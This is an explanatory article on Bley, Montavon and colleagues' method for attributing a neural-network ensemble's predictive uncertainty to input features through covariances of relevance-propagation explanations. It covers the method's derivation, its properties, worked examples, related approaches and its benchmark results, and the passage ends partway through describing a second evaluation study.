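# Grégoire Montavon and Colleagues on Explaining a Model's Predictive Uncertainty Through Second-Order Effects

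## What it means to explain why a model is unsure

A neural network makes a prediction from a set of input numbers, called features, and several techniques can estimate how far to trust that prediction. In *Explaining predictive uncertainty by exposing second-order effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) ask which features make a network unsure. They take several networks that predict the same thing, explain each network's prediction separately, and compute how those explanations vary together from one network to the next (their covariance). They find that the uncertainty comes mostly from second-order effects, which involve a feature multiplied by itself or by another feature.

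Florian Bley, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and Grégoire Montavon posted a first version of the paper in January 2024. The journal *Pattern Recognition* published it that November, and it is available open access as article 111171 in volume 160 (April 2025). Montavon, the corresponding author, was then a guest professor at Freie Universität Berlin. On 1 April 2025 he became a professor at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, where his group develops explanation methods for medical experts, according to an announcement by BIFOLD (the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data). He also leads a research group at BIFOLD.

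### Several predictions, one uncertainty

Uncertainty has a narrow meaning in this work: it is the spread of the predictions that an ensemble makes, an ensemble being several models with the same target. Suppose four networks predict tomorrow's noon electricity price, and their answers are 40, 42, 42 and 44 euros. The ensemble's prediction is the mean, 42. Its uncertainty is the variance, the average squared distance from that mean, which here is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. On another day the four answers are 22, 32, 52 and 62. The prediction is again 42, but the variance is now 250. For M networks with predictions $y_1, \dots, y_M$ and mean $\bar{y}$, the formula is

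$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m - \bar{y})^2,$$

and $s^2$ is the quantity that the method sets out to explain.

Networks trained on the same data can still differ because training is partly random. In a deep ensemble, each network starts from its own random weights and trains separately. The networks tend to make similar predictions where the data determine the answer, but randomness in training can make their predictions differ more elsewhere. An ensemble of M networks needs M training runs, whereas Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) needs only one. MC dropout runs the trained network several times on the same input, each time switching off a new random selection of neurons, for example one in ten. The variance of the resulting predictions is the uncertainty estimate.

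Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, follow the standard division of uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, for instance about conditions that are rare in its training data, and more data can generally reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and collecting more of the same kind of data does not remove it. Researchers disagree about whether the variance of an ensemble captures both.

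### Attribution and layer-wise relevance propagation

An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to an output. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by Samek, Arras, Montavon and colleagues, starts with linear models, where the right attribution is obvious. A linear model multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products, so feature $i$ contributes $R_i = w_i x_i$. These scores add up to the output, apart from any constant term in the model, a property called conservation. A feature raises the output if its score is positive and lowers it if its score is negative.

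A deep network has no single weight per feature. The simplest substitute is the slope of the output with respect to that feature, and this gives the attribution called Gradient × Input (GI):

$$\mathrm{GI}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear model, GI reproduces $w_i x_i$ exactly. In deep networks, its scores become noisy because the gradients change erratically between nearby inputs, a problem known as shattered gradients.

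Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Montavon and Samek introduced with four other researchers in 2015, instead works through the network one layer at a time. The network first makes its prediction as usual, and LRP stores the activation $a_j$ of every neuron. LRP then assigns the output neuron a relevance equal to the prediction and works backwards. It divides the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron k among the neurons j in the layer below, in proportion to how much each contributed to neuron k, and repeats this step until it reaches the input features. In the simplest version, the contribution of neuron j is its activation times the connecting weight, $a_j w_{jk}$. Each neuron passes on as much relevance as it received, so the scores at the input add up to the prediction, except for the share that goes to the network's bias terms (the constants added at each neuron).

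Bley and colleagues use a variant, the LRP-γ rule, which changes how the contribution of neuron j to neuron k is counted:

$$c_{jk} = \begin{cases} (1+\gamma)\, a_j w_{jk} & \text{if } w_{jk} > 0, \\ a_j w_{jk} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Neuron j then receives its share of the relevance of every neuron k above it:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_i c_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

The lower sum runs over all neurons i that feed into k, including the bias as a neuron with activation 1. The parameter γ ≥ 0 gives extra weight to positive contributions.

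For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs with activation 1, weights of 3 and −2, no bias, and a relevance of 1 to distribute. The inputs' relevance scores sum to 1 for any γ. With γ = 0, the scores are 3 and −2, which are large and nearly cancel. With γ = 0.2, the value the authors chose for their benchmark, the first contribution grows to 3.6 and the scores become 2.25 and −1.25. As γ grows without limit, the scores approach 1 and 0.

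Large scores of opposite sign are a problem because they compound. Over many layers, the plain rule produces scores that closely follow the network's gradient, so they are noisy like the gradient. Setting γ above zero reduces the cancellation at every step. This loses some detail about what counted against the prediction, though Samek and colleagues argue that in a deep stack of layers one can hardly identify each pixel's separate positive and negative effects.

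The formula assumes that inputs and activations are positive, which is false for a table of measurements centred on zero. For such data, Montavon and colleagues use a generalised rule that boosts contributions with the same sign as the neuron's total input. Like GI, both rules give no relevance to a feature whose value is exactly zero.

### Why the cause of the doubt matters

An electricity trader who sees a variance of 250 learns only to be careful. The hour in question may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the remedy is to collect more data of the missing kind. Or the inputs may be familiar, but small differences in them go with large differences in price. More data may then do little, and it makes more sense to measure something new or leave the decision to a person. The variance $s^2$ is the same in both cases, so Montavon and colleagues want to know which features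 it comes from.

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) had made a similar case in *Getting a CLUE* with two examples. A bank that knows which features make its loan-default model unsure can find which groups of customers are missing from its data. A doctor who knows which of a patient's measurements the model finds anomalous can look at those first.

The features that explain a model's prediction can be entirely different from those that explain its uncertainty. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give a minimal example in which an outcome has average X and spread Z. An explanation of the prediction attributes it entirely to X, even though Z alone determines how far the outcome may stray from the prediction.

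Antorán and colleagues add that an explanation of an uncertain prediction is suspect because it depends disproportionately on chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights. They therefore argue for explaining the uncertainty instead. Bley and colleagues make use of the same instability by measuring how explanations vary across networks.

### Attempts before 2024

In early 2024 there was not much to build on. Bley and colleagues cite three earlier approaches.

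The oldest is sensitivity analysis. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked with networks whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They split the variance of the prediction into an epistemic and an aleatoric part, took the square root of each, and asked how steeply each result σ changes with each feature, on average over N test points:

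$$I_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial \sigma(x_n)}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right|.$$

In artificial data where one variable shaped the curve and another set the noise level, the method correctly attributed epistemic uncertainty to the first and aleatoric uncertainty to the second. In a dataset on ship turbines, the temperature and pressure of the air at the compressor inlet never varied, so the trained model's predictions did not depend on them. Both still had high epistemic sensitivity, because changing either from its one known value would give the model an input unlike its training data.

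The weakness is that a slope measures what would happen if a feature changed a little, not how much the feature contributes to the present uncertainty. Where uncertainty peaks, a smooth curve is flat, so every feature would score zero exactly where an explanation is most needed. Samek and colleagues object more generally that sensitivity scores do not add up to the output and that their sign has no useful meaning. When Antorán and colleagues changed an image of a handwritten digit in the direction of greatest sensitivity, the uncertainty fell, but the digit ended up covered in what looked like noise. Depeweg and colleagues themselves concede that the method considers each variable in isolation.

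CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), the method of Antorán and colleagues, looks for a similar input about which the model would be confident. It needs a second network, a generative model that has learned to compress inputs into a short code z and to rebuild them from it. Starting from the code of the uncertain input $x_0$, the method adjusts z step by step so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}(y \mid x(z)) + d(x(z), x_0),$$

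where $x(z)$ is the rebuilt input, $\mathcal{H}$ the model's uncertainty about it and d its distance from the original. The difference between the final input and the original is the explanation. For an ambiguous digit this might be a redrawn lower stroke. Because the search takes place among codes, the result stays close to plausible data, which is a real advantage over following the slope.

CLUE requires training a good generative model and running a new optimisation for every input. Iversen and colleagues call CLUE and its extensions computationally demanding and difficult to implement. CLUE can also produce different confident inputs depending on the starting code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) addresses both problems, with one variant that collects a set of alternatives within a fixed distance of the original code and another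 that summarises CLUE's explanations for practitioners. Both variants still produce a changed input rather than dividing the existing uncertainty among the features.

Watson and colleagues do divide it. They use Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, with the features as players. The payoff $v(S)$ of a group of features S is, in their experiments, the average entropy of the model's prediction when only the features in S keep their values and the rest vary. (Entropy is high when a classifier spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers.) With d features in all, the score of feature j is the average difference it makes on joining a group:

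$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The scores are easy to read. In a network that classified digits as 4s or 9s, the upper loop of a 9 lowered the epistemic uncertainty. In one that classified film reviews, much of the entropy for one review came from the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

Bley and colleagues criticize Shapley values for the amount of computation they require. Calculating them means summing over every possible group of features, and the number of groups doubles with each added feature. At 40 features there are over 500 billion. Watson and colleagues calculate that a little over 0.1% of the groups carry half the total weight, but that is still more than half a billion. They use faster approximations in their own experiments, though they acknowledge that the assumptions behind these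 can cause substantial errors.

Besides these three, Iversen and colleagues list a gradient-based method for image classifiers from 2023 and two methods that compute Shapley values for other measures of uncertainty. Their own proposal is simpler than any of these. They train the network to output a variance alongside its prediction, then apply an ordinary attribution method, such as LRP, to the variance.

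All of these methods report on features one at a time, either as a score or as a changed value. A 19-year-old loan applicant with three mortgages is unusual, even though neither the age nor the number of mortgages is unusual on its own. A list with one entry per feature cannot show that the model's uncertainty comes from the combination.

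## From the variance of predictions to a covariance of explanations

To credit combinations of features with part of the uncertainty, Bley and colleagues use a table with one row and one column per feature. Cell (i, j) holds the score for the interaction between features i and j, and the diagonal cell (i, i) holds the score for feature i alone. They derive a way to fill this table using only ordinary attributions.

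### The derivation

The derivation begins by multiplying out the variance. For two networks the result is

$$s^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}y_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}y_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}y_1y_2 ,$$

so outputs of 5 and 1 give 6.25 + 0.25 − 2.5 = 4. For M networks, with m and m′ each running over the whole ensemble,

$$s^2 = \sum_{m,m'} b_{m,m'}\, y_m y_{m'}, \qquad b_{m,m'} = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{M}-\frac{1}{M^2} & \text{if } m=m', \\ -\frac{1}{M^2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

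This step is algebra and holds for any set of numbers. It turns the uncertainty into a weighted sum of products of two outputs. Bley and colleagues attribute each product separately and then add up the results with the same weights. This relies on the mild assumption that the attribution of a sum is the sum of the attributions.

The real choice is how to attribute a single product $y_m y_{m'}$. Let $\mathcal{E}(y_m)$ be the list of scores that explains network m's output, and $R_{im}$ the score of feature i in that list. Bley and colleagues propose the outer product of the two lists, which multiplies every score in one by every score in the other:

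$$\mathcal{E}(y_m y_{m'}) = \mathcal{E}(y_m) \otimes \mathcal{E}(y_{m'}), \qquad \text{with } R_{im}R_{jm'} \text{ in cell } (i,j).$$

With linear models, there is little choice in how to assign terms to pairs of features. The product $(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)(v_1x_1 + v_2x_2)$ expands into four terms, and each has an obvious cell in the table of pairs. For example, $w_1v_2x_1x_2$ goes to the pair (1, 2). A deep network has no such expansion, and other rules would also produce a table with the right total. Integrated Hessians, an earlier method for scoring pairs of features, instead integrates a model's second derivatives along a path to the input.

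The rest is algebra again. Putting the outer products into the weighted sum gives, for cell (i, j),

$$\sum_{m,m'} b_{m,m'}R_{im}R_{jm'} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m R_{im}R_{jm} - \bar R_i \bar R_j,$$

where $\bar R_i$ is feature i's average score over the ensemble. The right-hand side is the covariance of the two features' scores, which also equals the average product of their deviations from their own averages. The whole table is therefore

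$$\mathcal{E}(s^2) = \mathrm{Cov}_m\big(\mathcal{E}(y_m)\big).$$

The method is called CovLRP when the ordinary explanations come from LRP, and CovGI when they come from Gradient × Input. If the networks have several outputs, such as prices for 24 hours, one can take the sum of the 24 variances as the uncertainty and explain it by adding up the 24 tables.

### Where the outer product comes from

The outer product comes from BiLRP, a method Montavon had helped develop for a different problem. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) uses it to explain why a model rates two inputs as similar, for example two scanned pages of historical astronomical tables. The model passes both inputs, x and x′, through the same network to get two lists of h numbers, φ(x) and φ(x′). The similarity is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching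 entries. If the network is linear, the similarity splits exactly into terms that each contain one feature of x and one feature of x′, so pairs of features are the natural unit of explanation.

For deep networks, Eberle and colleagues derived a rule that passes relevance backwards from pairs of neurons to pairs of neurons in the layer below. At each layer they approximate a pair's relevance by a simple function of the activations below it, and expand that function as a Taylor series around a reference point. They choose the point so that the constant and first-order terms vanish, which leaves only terms for pairs. They then prove that running ordinary LRP on each of the h outputs, once per input, leads to exactly the same scores:

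$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(x,x') = \sum_{k=1}^{h} \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_k, x) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\phi_k, x').$$

In BiLRP, the outer product follows from a derivation, though one that rests on approximations. Bley and colleagues apply it to the variance formula, which multiplies two networks' outputs for one input, rather than one network's outputs for two inputs as in BiLRP. They do not repeat the Taylor argument for this case. They call their rule "inspired by" BiLRP and defend it by the properties it preserves.

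They also do not restrict which attribution method is used in the covariance. Eberle and colleagues were more cautious about BiLRP. They said that other methods could replace LRP in the formula, but that the Taylor expansion would no longer justify the result. Gradient × Input (GI) is a partial exception, because BiLRP with γ = 0 reduces to a formula made of GI attributions. CovLRP and CovGI therefore have more theoretical support than, for example, a covariance of Shapley values.

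### Four properties

Bley and colleagues prove four propositions about the table. The first is conservation, which means that if each network's scores add up to its output, then all the cells of the table add up to $s^2$. This follows from the textbook rule that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances among its parts. The rule also makes the outer product look less arbitrary, because when each output is a sum of feature scores, writing out the variance of that sum gives the covariance table.

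Real networks do not quite meet the condition, because their biases absorb some of the relevance. (Eberle and colleagues likewise prove conservation for BiLRP only for networks whose biases are zero.) The error in the total depends on how much the absorbed amount varies across the ensemble. Suppose two networks predict 5 and 1, so that $s^2$ = 4. If the biases absorb 1 in each network, the feature scores sum to 4 and 0, and the table still adds up to 4. If they absorb 2 in the network that predicts 5 and nothing in the other, the sums are 3 and 1, and the table adds up to only 1. If these amounts are swapped, the sums are 5 and −1, and the table adds up to 9. The total can therefore be too low or too high, but the error is easy to detect by comparing the total with $s^2$.

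The second proposition is that irrelevant features stay at zero. If feature i has a score of zero for every network, every cell in row i and column i is zero, so the feature contributes nothing to the uncertainty, either alone or in combination with other features. The same is true if the feature's score is merely equal across networks, since a constant has no covariance with anything. A feature can therefore be the main reason for every network's prediction and still contribute nothing to the uncertainty, like the X in Watson and colleagues' example.

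The third covers linear networks, $y_m = w_m^\top x$, with the attribution $w_i x_i$ for each feature. The table is then

$$\mathcal{E}(s^2) = \mathrm{Cov}_m(w_m) \odot xx^\top,$$

where ⊙ means multiplying cell by cell, so that cell (i, j) contains $\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, w_j)\,x_i x_j$. A feature contributes on its own only if its value is not zero and the networks disagree about its weight. Two features add to the uncertainty jointly if the disagreements line up, meaning that the networks with a higher score for one also tend to have a higher score for the other. If a higher score for one goes with a lower score for the other, the cell is negative and the pair reduces the uncertainty.

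The fourth proposition extends this to CovGI on networks that are piecewise linear, as networks with the common ReLU activation are. Such a network computes a linear function within each small region of inputs, and a different one in the next region. Inside a region,

$$\mathcal{E}(s^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla^2 s^2(x) \odot xx^\top,$$

where $\nabla^2 s^2$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the uncertainty. The proof differentiates $s^2$ twice. Each network's own second derivatives are zero inside a region, so only products of slopes survive, and these add up to twice the covariance of the networks' gradients. CovGI therefore measures how the uncertainty curves, whereas the sensitivity analysis of Depeweg and colleagues measures how steeply it rises.

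"Second-order" in the paper's title covers squared terms of single features as well as interactions between features. In the linear case, feature $i$'s diagonal cell contains $\mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,x_i^2$, which is as much a second-order term as $x_1x_2$, so an explanation that keeps only the diagonal is still second-order.

The same algebra puts the paper's headline finding, that second-order effects dominate uncertainty, in perspective. Within one region, write each network as $y_m = w_m^\top x + c_m$, with $c_m$ the constant that its biases produce. Then

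$$s^2 = x^\top \mathrm{Cov}(w)\,x + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(w,c)^\top x + \mathrm{Var}(c).$$

The CovGI table contains only the first of the three terms. If the constants are the same in all networks, the uncertainty is purely second-order. So the finding is largely a consequence of measuring uncertainty by a variance, which is a square. The size of the omitted terms in trained networks has to be measured, and Bley and colleagues do not report it.

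### One score per feature

A table of pairs is hard to read or to draw, so Bley and colleagues define two ways to reduce it to a single score per feature. Writing $R_{ij}$ for the content of cell (i, j), they are

$$r_i^{\text{diag}} = R_{ii}, \qquad r_i^{\text{marg}} = R_{ii} + \sum_{j \neq i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{ji}\right) = \sum_j R_{ij}.$$

The diagonal summary, diag, keeps each feature's own term and drops the interactions. Its scores are variances, so they cannot be negative, and no feature can appear to reduce the uncertainty. The marginal summary, marg, splits each interaction equally between the two features involved, which is the same as summing a row because the table is symmetric. A marg score is also the covariance between one feature's score and the sum of all the scores, which equals the network's output under conservation. Marg scores can be negative,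 and they add up to the same total as the table.

Two small ensembles show how far the summaries can diverge. Each consists of two linear networks with two input features. In ensemble A, the networks have weights (3, 2) and (1, 0). For the input x = (1, 1), the attributions equal the weights, the outputs are 5 and 1, and $s^2$ = 4. The average attribution is (2, 1), and the networks deviate from it by (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so every cell of the covariance table is 1. In ensemble B, the weights are (3, 0) and (1, 2). For the same input, both outputs are 3 and $s^2$ = 0. The average attribution is again (2, 1), but the deviations are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so each feature's own term is still 1 while the interactions are −1.

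| | A, x = (1, 1) | B, x = (1, 1) | B, x = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 5 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and −1 |
| $s^2$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Own terms | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Each interaction cell | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| diag | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| marg | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |

For x = (1, 1), the two ensembles have the same average prediction, the same average explanation and the same diag scores, yet only ensemble A is uncertain. The networks in B disagree about how much each feature matters, but their disagreements cancel, which shows up only in the interactions.

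An ensemble like B can arise in practice when two features nearly always have the same value in the training data. Training then determines the sum of their weights but not how the sum is divided between them, so separately trained networks can divide it differently and still agree on every familiar input. The last column of the table shows an input that breaks the pattern, x = (1, −1). The outputs are 3 and −1, the interactions change sign, and $s^2$ rises from 0 to 4, but diag stays the same because only the combination of values is unusual, as with the 19-year-old who has three mortgages.

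The interactions show only how the features' scores vary together across the ensemble, not how features interact inside a single network. Suppose each network multiplies two features and scales the product by its own constant, and the attribution method splits each output equally between them. All four cells of their covariance matrix are then equal, so each feature's own term is as large as the interaction, even though neither feature could produce any output without the other.

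Marg, for its part, is close to something that existed already. Applying ordinary Gradient × Input to the uncertainty itself gives

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial x_i} = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_m\big(\mathrm{GI}_i(y_m),\, y_m\big),$$

which under conservation is exactly twice the marg score of CovGI. Biases aside, the two rank the features identically. What CovGI adds to plain GI is therefore the separation of own terms from interactions, and it is lost again when marg merges them. In the paper's benchmarks diag did better than marg on average, in spite of its blindness to cancellation.

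### What it costs

The variance formula contains M² products, but the covariance form needs only M explanations, one per network, so an ensemble of ten networks requires ten runs of LRP. The method works with any technique that measures uncertainty by the variance of several predictions, including deep ensembles and MC dropout.

Only the interactions take much memory when there are many features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so a full table would have about 2.5 billion cells. Neither summary requires this table, because diag is a variance per feature and marg is a covariance between each feature's score and the total. To examine particular interactions, one can store the M attributions and compute those cells when needed. BiLRP saves memory in a similar way.

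Each cell in the table is computed from only one pair of scores per network. The table divides this particular ensemble's variance exactly, apart from the bias problem, but it is a rougher guide to what another ensemble would show. With ten networks, two features whose scores are unrelated will typically have a correlation of around 0.3, positive or negative, by chance.

### Uncertain predictions and uncertain explanations

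In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2020) had already run LRP on many versions of a network and looked at how the results vary, but their question was how far to trust an explanation. They sample networks, for instance with MC dropout, compute a heatmap of pixel scores for each, and take percentiles pixel by pixel. If a pixel's score is positive at the 5th percentile, it is positive in about 95% of the heatmaps. In one photograph that a network classified as a castle, ordinary LRP also gave positive relevance to a gas lamppost. At the 5th percentile the castle kept its positive relevance but the lamppost did not, so Bykov and colleagues regard the lamppost's relevance as uncertain.

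Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, develop this idea for networks whose weights follow a probability distribution, and explicitly distinguish it from work on the uncertainty of the prediction. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, generalise the idea. They define an explanation distribution, the distribution of attributions that results from sampling models, and summarise it by its mean, variance, percentiles and other statistics.

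The variance in that list equals the diag score up to a constant factor. Bley and colleagues divide by M, the number of sampled models, and Chen and colleagues divide by M − 1, so with ten networks Chen and colleagues' scores are a ninth larger but rank the features identically. Chen and colleagues interpret the number as the spread of the explanation, whereas Bley and colleagues interpret it as a feature's contribution to the model's uncertainty. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) write in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that knowing why a system is uncertain helps people to understand its limits and reduce the uncertainty, while knowing how uncertain an explanation is helps them to decide how much to rely on it.

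Whether one number can serve both purposes depends on where the variation comes from. Sokol and colleagues warn that common definitions of explanation uncertainty mix variation due to the model with variation due to the explanation method, which may itself involve chance. Chen and colleagues separate the two. For feature i, with θ the sampled model and ξ the explanation method's own randomness,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_i) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R_i \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R_i \mid \theta)\big].$$

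The last term is zero for LRP and GI because they always give the same scores for the same network and input. All the variation in their scores then comes from differences between the networks, as does $s^2$. A method that relies on random sampling adds noise unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) state that equating the two readings requires an attribution method that is linear in the prediction and obeys conservation. They accept LRP, among other methods, but exclude Shapley values estimated by random sampling. Bley and colleagues, by contrast, allow any attribution method. Conservation links the scores to $s^2$. Without it, the features' variances and covariances can still be computed, but they need not add up to the uncertainty, and there is no reason to call them contributions to it. Even with conservation,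 the diag scores are only part of the sum, as ensemble B shows.

A feature's diag score is therefore its share in an account of the uncertainty, which is a weaker claim than that the feature causes the uncertainty in the everyday sense. If a feature caused the uncertainty, removing it should make the networks agree more. In ensemble A with x = (1, 1), setting the first feature to zero leaves outputs of 2 and 0, and $s^2$ falls from 4 to 1. In ensemble B, it leaves outputs of 0 and 2, and $s^2$ rises from 0 to 1, although the feature has the same diag score in both ensembles. For linear networks without biases, removing a feature lowers $s^2$ by the feature's own term plus all of its interaction cells. Marg includes half of those cells, and diag includes none. In a deep network, that sum is only a guide, because removing a feature can move the input into a region where the networks compute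 different functions.

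## How well the explanations performed in tests

Bley and colleagues tested their explanations with feature flipping, which removes an input's features one at a time, starting with those the explanation ranks as most relevant, and recomputes the uncertainty $s^2$ after each removal. A good ranking makes the uncertainty drop early, which gives a lower score, measured as the area under the flipping curve (AUFC). For example, an order that leaves 40%, 20% and 10% of the original uncertainty after three successive removals has an area of about 0.38, while one that leaves 90%, 50% and 10% has an area of 0.65.

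A network cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature means replacing its value. Bley and colleagues draw the replacement at random from a statistical model of the data, given the values of the remaining features. A fixed replacement such as zero could produce a combination of values that never occurs, which might itself add to the ensemble's uncertainty.

### The 2024 benchmark

The benchmark has seven datasets, each a table from which a network predicts numbers. They cover errors in temperature forecasts, Californian house prices, wine quality, the release years of songs, bicycle rentals in Seoul, a simulated robot arm (kin8nm) and French electricity prices. For each dataset, Bley and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of ten networks with layers of 900, 600 and 300 neurons. They repeated the experiment with MC dropout, sampling ten variants of one such network at a dropout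 rate of 0.1. Each score is an average over the 100 test inputs with the highest uncertainty.

The competing methods explain $s^2$ directly, as an ordinary output. They are LRP, GI, sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling, and the last two need more computation. Integrated Gradients averages the slope for each feature along a straight line from a reference input, here the training mean, to the actual input, then multiplies it by the feature's distance from the reference. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. The average AUFC over the seven datasets was as follows:

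| Method | Deep ensemble | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|
| CovLRP-diag | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| CovLRP-marg | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| CovGI-diag | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| GI | 0.338 | 0.432 |
| CovGI-marg | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

CovLRP-diag was best or tied for best in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and uncertainty estimate. On kin8nm with deep ensembles, Shapley sampling did best (0.357), and CovLRP-marg (0.372) was also slightly better than CovLRP-diag (0.375). On the Seoul data with dropout, CovGI-diag did better than CovLRP-diag (0.584 against 0.594). Bley and colleagues do not explain either exception. Kin8nm has only eight features, which makes Shapley values easier to estimate, but the Californian housing data also have eight, and there Shapley sampling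 did clearly worse than CovLRP-diag (0.380 against 0.316).

The tables in the 2024 preprint have no error bars, and each deep-ensemble score comes from a single ensemble per dataset. A gap like the one between 0.584 and 0.594 could therefore be chance. Consistency across datasets is better evidence than the averages. CovLRP-diag scored better than plain LRP in 13 of the 14 combinations and tied in the other. It won all seven comparisons with deep ensembles, which would happen about once in 128 tries if the two methods were equally good. The dropout results use the same seven datasets, so they are not fully independent evidence. CovLRP-marg beat plain LRP in seven combinations and lost in the other seven.

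### Why dropping the interactions helped

Bley and colleagues take these results as support for including second-order effects. The best summary was diag, which drops all interactions between features but is still a second-order explanation, so its success does not contradict the claim that second-order effects dominate. Diag beat marg in 27 of 28 comparisons across CovLRP and CovGI, which means that the part of the explanation that concerns pairs of features did not help in this test.

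That is surprising, because in a linear ensemble marg often gives the better order. For example, suppose features A and B each have an own term of 4 and share two interaction cells of 4, while C has an own term of 5 and no interactions. The total is 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 21. Diag ranks C first, so setting the features to zero in its order reduces the uncertainty from 21 to 16, then 4, then 0. Marg scores A and B at 8 each and ranks C last, which reduces the uncertainty from 21 to 9, then 5, then 0. Marg's order is better but still not ideal. Removing A also removes its interaction with B, so C would be the best feature to remove next, but marg keeps B second because the ranking is fixed at the start.

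Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions are intrinsically hard to assign to single features and hold only near the original input. As flipping replaces more values, the input moves away from the one the method explained, and the interaction terms become unreliable. They describe diag as a more global and therefore more robust explanation. Linear networks make this plausible because, as in ensemble B, an interaction changes sign when one of its two features does, while a feature's own term does not depend on the other features. One could test this explanation by recomputing the table after every removal and checking whether marg then performs as well as diag, but Bley and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

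GI and CovGI-marg scored almost the same in the feature-flipping test because they rank features identically apart from the effect of biases. Their average scores were 0.338 and 0.343 with deep ensembles, and 0.432 and 0.434 with dropout. All of CovGI's improvement over GI therefore comes from the diagonal summary.

In a linear ensemble without biases, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, both with a reference point of zero, also reduce to marg. The uncertainty is then a sum of squares and products, and both methods give a feature its own square plus half of each product it shares. Real networks are not linear, but with dropout the averages of all four methods lie between 0.422 and 0.438. With deep ensembles, Shapley sampling did noticeably better than the other three. Calling these baselines first-order is a little misleading, because the single score they give each feature already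 includes second-order effects, with the feature's own term and its interactions merged. The benchmark shows that it helps to separate the two and discard the interactions, but it does not measure how much of the uncertainty is second-order.

Plain LRP fails in another way. As Bley and colleagues set it up, it divides each network's squared deviation from the mean among the features in proportion to their contributions to that network's prediction. Consider two linear networks, $10x_1 + x_2$ and $10x_1 - x_2$, at the input (1, 1). Their outputs are 11 and 9, so $s^2$ = 1, and they differ only in the second feature's coefficient. With γ = 0, plain LRP gives the first feature 1.01 and the second −0.01, because the first dominates both predictions. CovLRP gives them 0 and 1, which is clearly better. Still, plain LRP came within 0.02 of CovLRP-diag on average with deep ensembles, so failures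 this extreme cannot have been common.

The remaining gap, between CovLRP-diag and CovGI-diag, depends on the quality of the underlying attributions. Bley and colleagues credit LRP's greater robustness. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, put a number on this. They prove that LRP-γ can increase the total size of the relevance scores, ignoring signs, by at most a factor of

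$$1 + \frac{2c}{1-c+\gamma}$$

per layer, where c is the largest ratio of negative to positive input at any active neuron. For a neuron with contributions of 3 and −2, c is 2/3, and the factor is 5 with γ = 0 but 3.5 with γ = 0.2. Over three such layers the limits are 125 and about 43. Smaller scores with less cancellation leave less room for erratic differences between networks, which would inflate the variances.

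A very large γ also causes problems, because the explanations become coarse and stop distinguishing between different outputs. Maess and colleagues found that the best value depends on the evaluation method. For a network that classified photographs, γ = 0.3 scored best on a flipping test, whereas 0.04 scored best on their own measure, which rewards both stability and sensitivity to the output. Bley and colleagues chose 0.2 heuristically for the benchmark and report no other values, so it is unclear how much of CovLRP's lead over CovGI depends on that choice.

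### A second study with eight metrics

Schiller and colleagues tested the diagonal form of the method on Wine Quality, a dataset with 11 features that also appears in the 2024 benchmark, and on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. They used small networks and introduced variation through MC dropout and MC dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of neurons. For Wine Quality, they computed the variance of five kinds of attribution: LRP, Integrated Gradients, GI, sampled Shapley values (SHAP) and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. They included SHAP and LIME because they expected them to fail.

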